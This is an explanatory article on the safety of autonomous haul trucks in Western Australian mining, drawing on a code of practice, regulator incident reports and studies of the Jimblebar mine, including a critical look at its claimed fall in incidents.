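Western Australia has more experience of this than almost anywhere else. Its main guidance is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice that courts can use as evidence of what a mine should have known. Under the code, mine planners should keep people and manned vehicles out of the autonomous area where possible, if necessary by giving light vehicles their own roads. They should also control each entrance, put up signs and perimeter protection, and plan where fuel bays, workshops and lunch rooms go, because these bring people near the trucks.

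Those who wrote the code held a workshop in 2014 with the international committee drafting ISO 17757, so that the two documents would agree. The 2019 edition of the standard covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in mining and earth-moving, and treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the truck, the communications and the control room. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) argues that both the code and the standard pay too little attention to how people and the technology work together.

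Staff called builders first draw the zone on a digital map, marking the roads, loading areas and turning loops that the autonomous trucks may use. A driver who wants to enter needs a permit for the pit and a vehicle equipped to broadcast its position. The system surrounds each such vehicle with a virtual safety bubble, and a truck brakes if its planned path would cross the bubble. A screen in the manned vehicle shows nearby trucks, each with a "permission line" that marks the stretch of road it is about to use.

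The gate controls who enters, but it does not separate them from the trucks once they are inside. A driver's safety then depends on the map, the radio network, the positioning equipment and the nearest truck's brakes all working, and on the driver reading the screen correctly.

People who need a truck-free area can close it electronically. At one mine, light-vehicle drivers locked an active mining area by pressing a button. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite cases in which trucks drove in because a driver had forgotten to press it or had not pressed it properly. The padlock in a factory cell serves the same purpose but gives better evidence that it has worked, because the worker can pull at the locked switch and find that it does not move.

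Controllers handle access requests alongside their other work. Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), includes an interview with a controller who described looking after about 25 trucks, with one builder, as "relentless". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite other research that found controllers who went up to six hours without a break. Controllers complained that routine access requests interrupted map-building, which needs long periods of concentration. A map-building mistake can send a truck where nobody on the ground expects it.

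### A turn that existed only on the map

*Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* (WorkSafe WA's Significant Incident Report No. 226) describes a collision caused by such a mismatch between map and ground one night in August 2014. A control room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right and drive around a loop to a position under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had put up signs for them or marked them on the ground.

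A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know that the truck was about to turn, saw it too late, and tried to swerve. The truck detected the cart in its path but, at about 40 kilometres per hour, could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the driver.

The regulator blamed the missing markings and the mine's poor process for managing changes to its roads. The water cart had a screen on which the driver could have followed the truck's path. Such a screen is useful but a weak substitute for a signpost, because a driver has to look away from the road to read it. In another incident, a light vehicle and a truck stopped about four metres apart after the light vehicle's driver had been concentrating on a screen mounted between the front seats. In a third incident, a driver was zooming out on his screen to find a truck's permission line when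 the truck's headlights turned towards him.

The code of practice, published the year after the collision, lists failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one among the risks that mines should consider. Mines would avoid most of this risk if the control system released a new road only after someone in the pit had confirmed that the markings were in place.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents with autonomous trucks that the regulator published between 2010 and May 2021. In the most common kind, with 18 cases, a manned vehicle entered an autonomous truck's path and made it brake. The two collided in seven of these cases. That proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often such intrusions lead to collisions, because mines are far more likely to report the ones that end badly. In at least one case the light-vehicle driver reported nothing, and only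 a replay of the system's data revealed the near miss.

That driver had crossed an intersection less than ten metres in front of a turning truck without stopping. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably trusted the truck to brake, which it did. People who work around autonomous trucks every day see them stop reliably, and some may come to rely on the emergency brake as they would on an ordinary traffic rule.

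Vehicles driven by people can also be a danger in an autonomous zone. In October 2018, a worker went to recover an autonomous truck that had stopped on a ramp, while other trucks passed it in a single lane. The worker started the truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of another. Every component had worked as designed, but the recovered truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and nothing in the cab indicated this.

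### Two trucks that drove off

The most instructive case for anyone who has to approach a stopped machine happened in December 2019. DMIRS's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), Significant Incident Report No. 286 by the same regulator under an earlier name, gives the sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and several vehicles lost contact with the system.
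2. Two autonomous trucks stopped. Staff believed that the trucks had lost contact too and could not start again by themselves.
3. The mine sent two operators to board the trucks and drive them away. Meanwhile, staff deactivated the other vehicles in the area in the system.
4. As the operators reached the trucks, someone deactivated the last of these vehicles. This removed the safety bubble that had been holding the trucks.
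5. Both trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.

One operator got into the cab and took control. The other jumped clear as the second truck drove past. Neither was hurt.

The trucks had stopped because of the vehicles around them and had never lost contact. They were in exception mode, in which a truck can drive off as soon as the obstruction is gone. The operators needed them in suspended mode, in which a truck stays put until someone releases it. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them. DMIRS suggests that earlier communication failures may have made such recoveries seem routine.

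Both trucks restarted automatically without detecting the people about to climb aboard. A manual reset like the one in a robot cell would have kept the trucks still.

DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, make those states recognisable in the field, train staff to check them, and consider moving stranded trucks by remote control instead. Remote control is the strongest of these measures because it removes the need to go near the truck. The others still depend on someone reading a light correctly, even when tired and at night. A ground-level switch that disables the truck, and that the operator locks before climbing, would protect even someone who had misunderstood why the truck had stopped.

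The horn probably saved the second operator, but it gives people little time to get clear. Under the 2026 code of practice for mine traffic, drivers should sound two beeps and wait five seconds before moving forward. That is long enough to step away from a wheel, but perhaps not to climb down a ladder.

### The fall in incidents at Jimblebar

In contrast to these cases, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the overall rate of haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years in which the company introduced autonomous trucks. The rate covers both manned and driverless trucks.

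The study they cite for it, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), reports averages that suggest a much smaller effect. It covers 998 incidents at the mine. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, manned trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours of driving and driverless trucks 866, a difference of about 10 per cent. Even this difference could be due to chance. If the 998 incidents were independent and divided evenly between the two kinds of truck, two equally safe fleets would differ by at least this much about 8 times in 100.

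If both rates had stayed constant, replacing every manned truck would have lowered the overall rate by only 10 per cent. For it to fall by 90 per cent, the rates themselves must have changed a great deal over the period, which could have happened in two very different ways.

If the driverless trucks had 3,000 incidents per million hours in their first year and then 900, 300, 100 and 30 in the next four, they would average 866 but end up far safer than the manned trucks. Automation would then deserve most of the credit, despite a dangerous start. But if the manned trucks improved just as quickly, the cause must be something that affected both, such as better roads, more experienced staff or a change in what people reported. The mine had opened only in 2013, and a new mine has plenty to improve in its first years. Nobody can separate these effects without comparing the mine to a similar one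 that kept its drivers.

Differences in reporting may also have made the driverless trucks look worse than they were. An autonomous system records every hard stop, whereas a driver who brakes sharply and hits nothing may not report it.

Incident rates also don't measure the clearest benefit of removing the driver, which is that an accident can't injure a driver who isn't there. In May 2018 an autonomous truck at a Western Australian mine slid down a wet ramp and rolled onto the side with the cab. It counts as one incident, as it would have with a driver inside, but the cab was empty. A driverless fleet with the same incident rate as a manned one would probably injure fewer people.

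Newer figures come mainly from the mining companies. BHP said in 2022 that safety at Jimblebar had continued to improve, and Rio Tinto reported in 2023 that its autonomous sites had about a tenth as many near-collisions as its manned ones. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the sites may differ in age, layout and traffic. It makes a real reduction in collisions more believable than the Jimblebar figure alone does. The 53 public summaries cannot show whether the collision rate fell, because they omit the hours driven and the number of autonomous trucks was growing fast, with 706 in Australia in 2022.

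The kind of incident did change at Jimblebar. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most frequent hazard for manned trucks was the driver's awareness, and for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects on it. People still have to deal with those conditions. In *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023), 25 workers at a Western Australian mine described the jobs that automation had left them, including clearing objects that the trucks had detected and building the virtual mine.

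Water is a particular problem because crews spray the roads to keep down dust, and a driverless truck may not detect that the surface has become slippery. Ten of the 53 summaries describe trucks that lost their grip on wet roads. In March 2019 an empty truck at Jimblebar slid into the path of a loaded one during a storm, according to Fully Loaded's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines attract Department of Mines*. Both were driverless, so nobody was hurt. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that such a slide could kill a driver who trusts the trucks to stop and pulls out in front of one on a road that a water cart has just sprayed.
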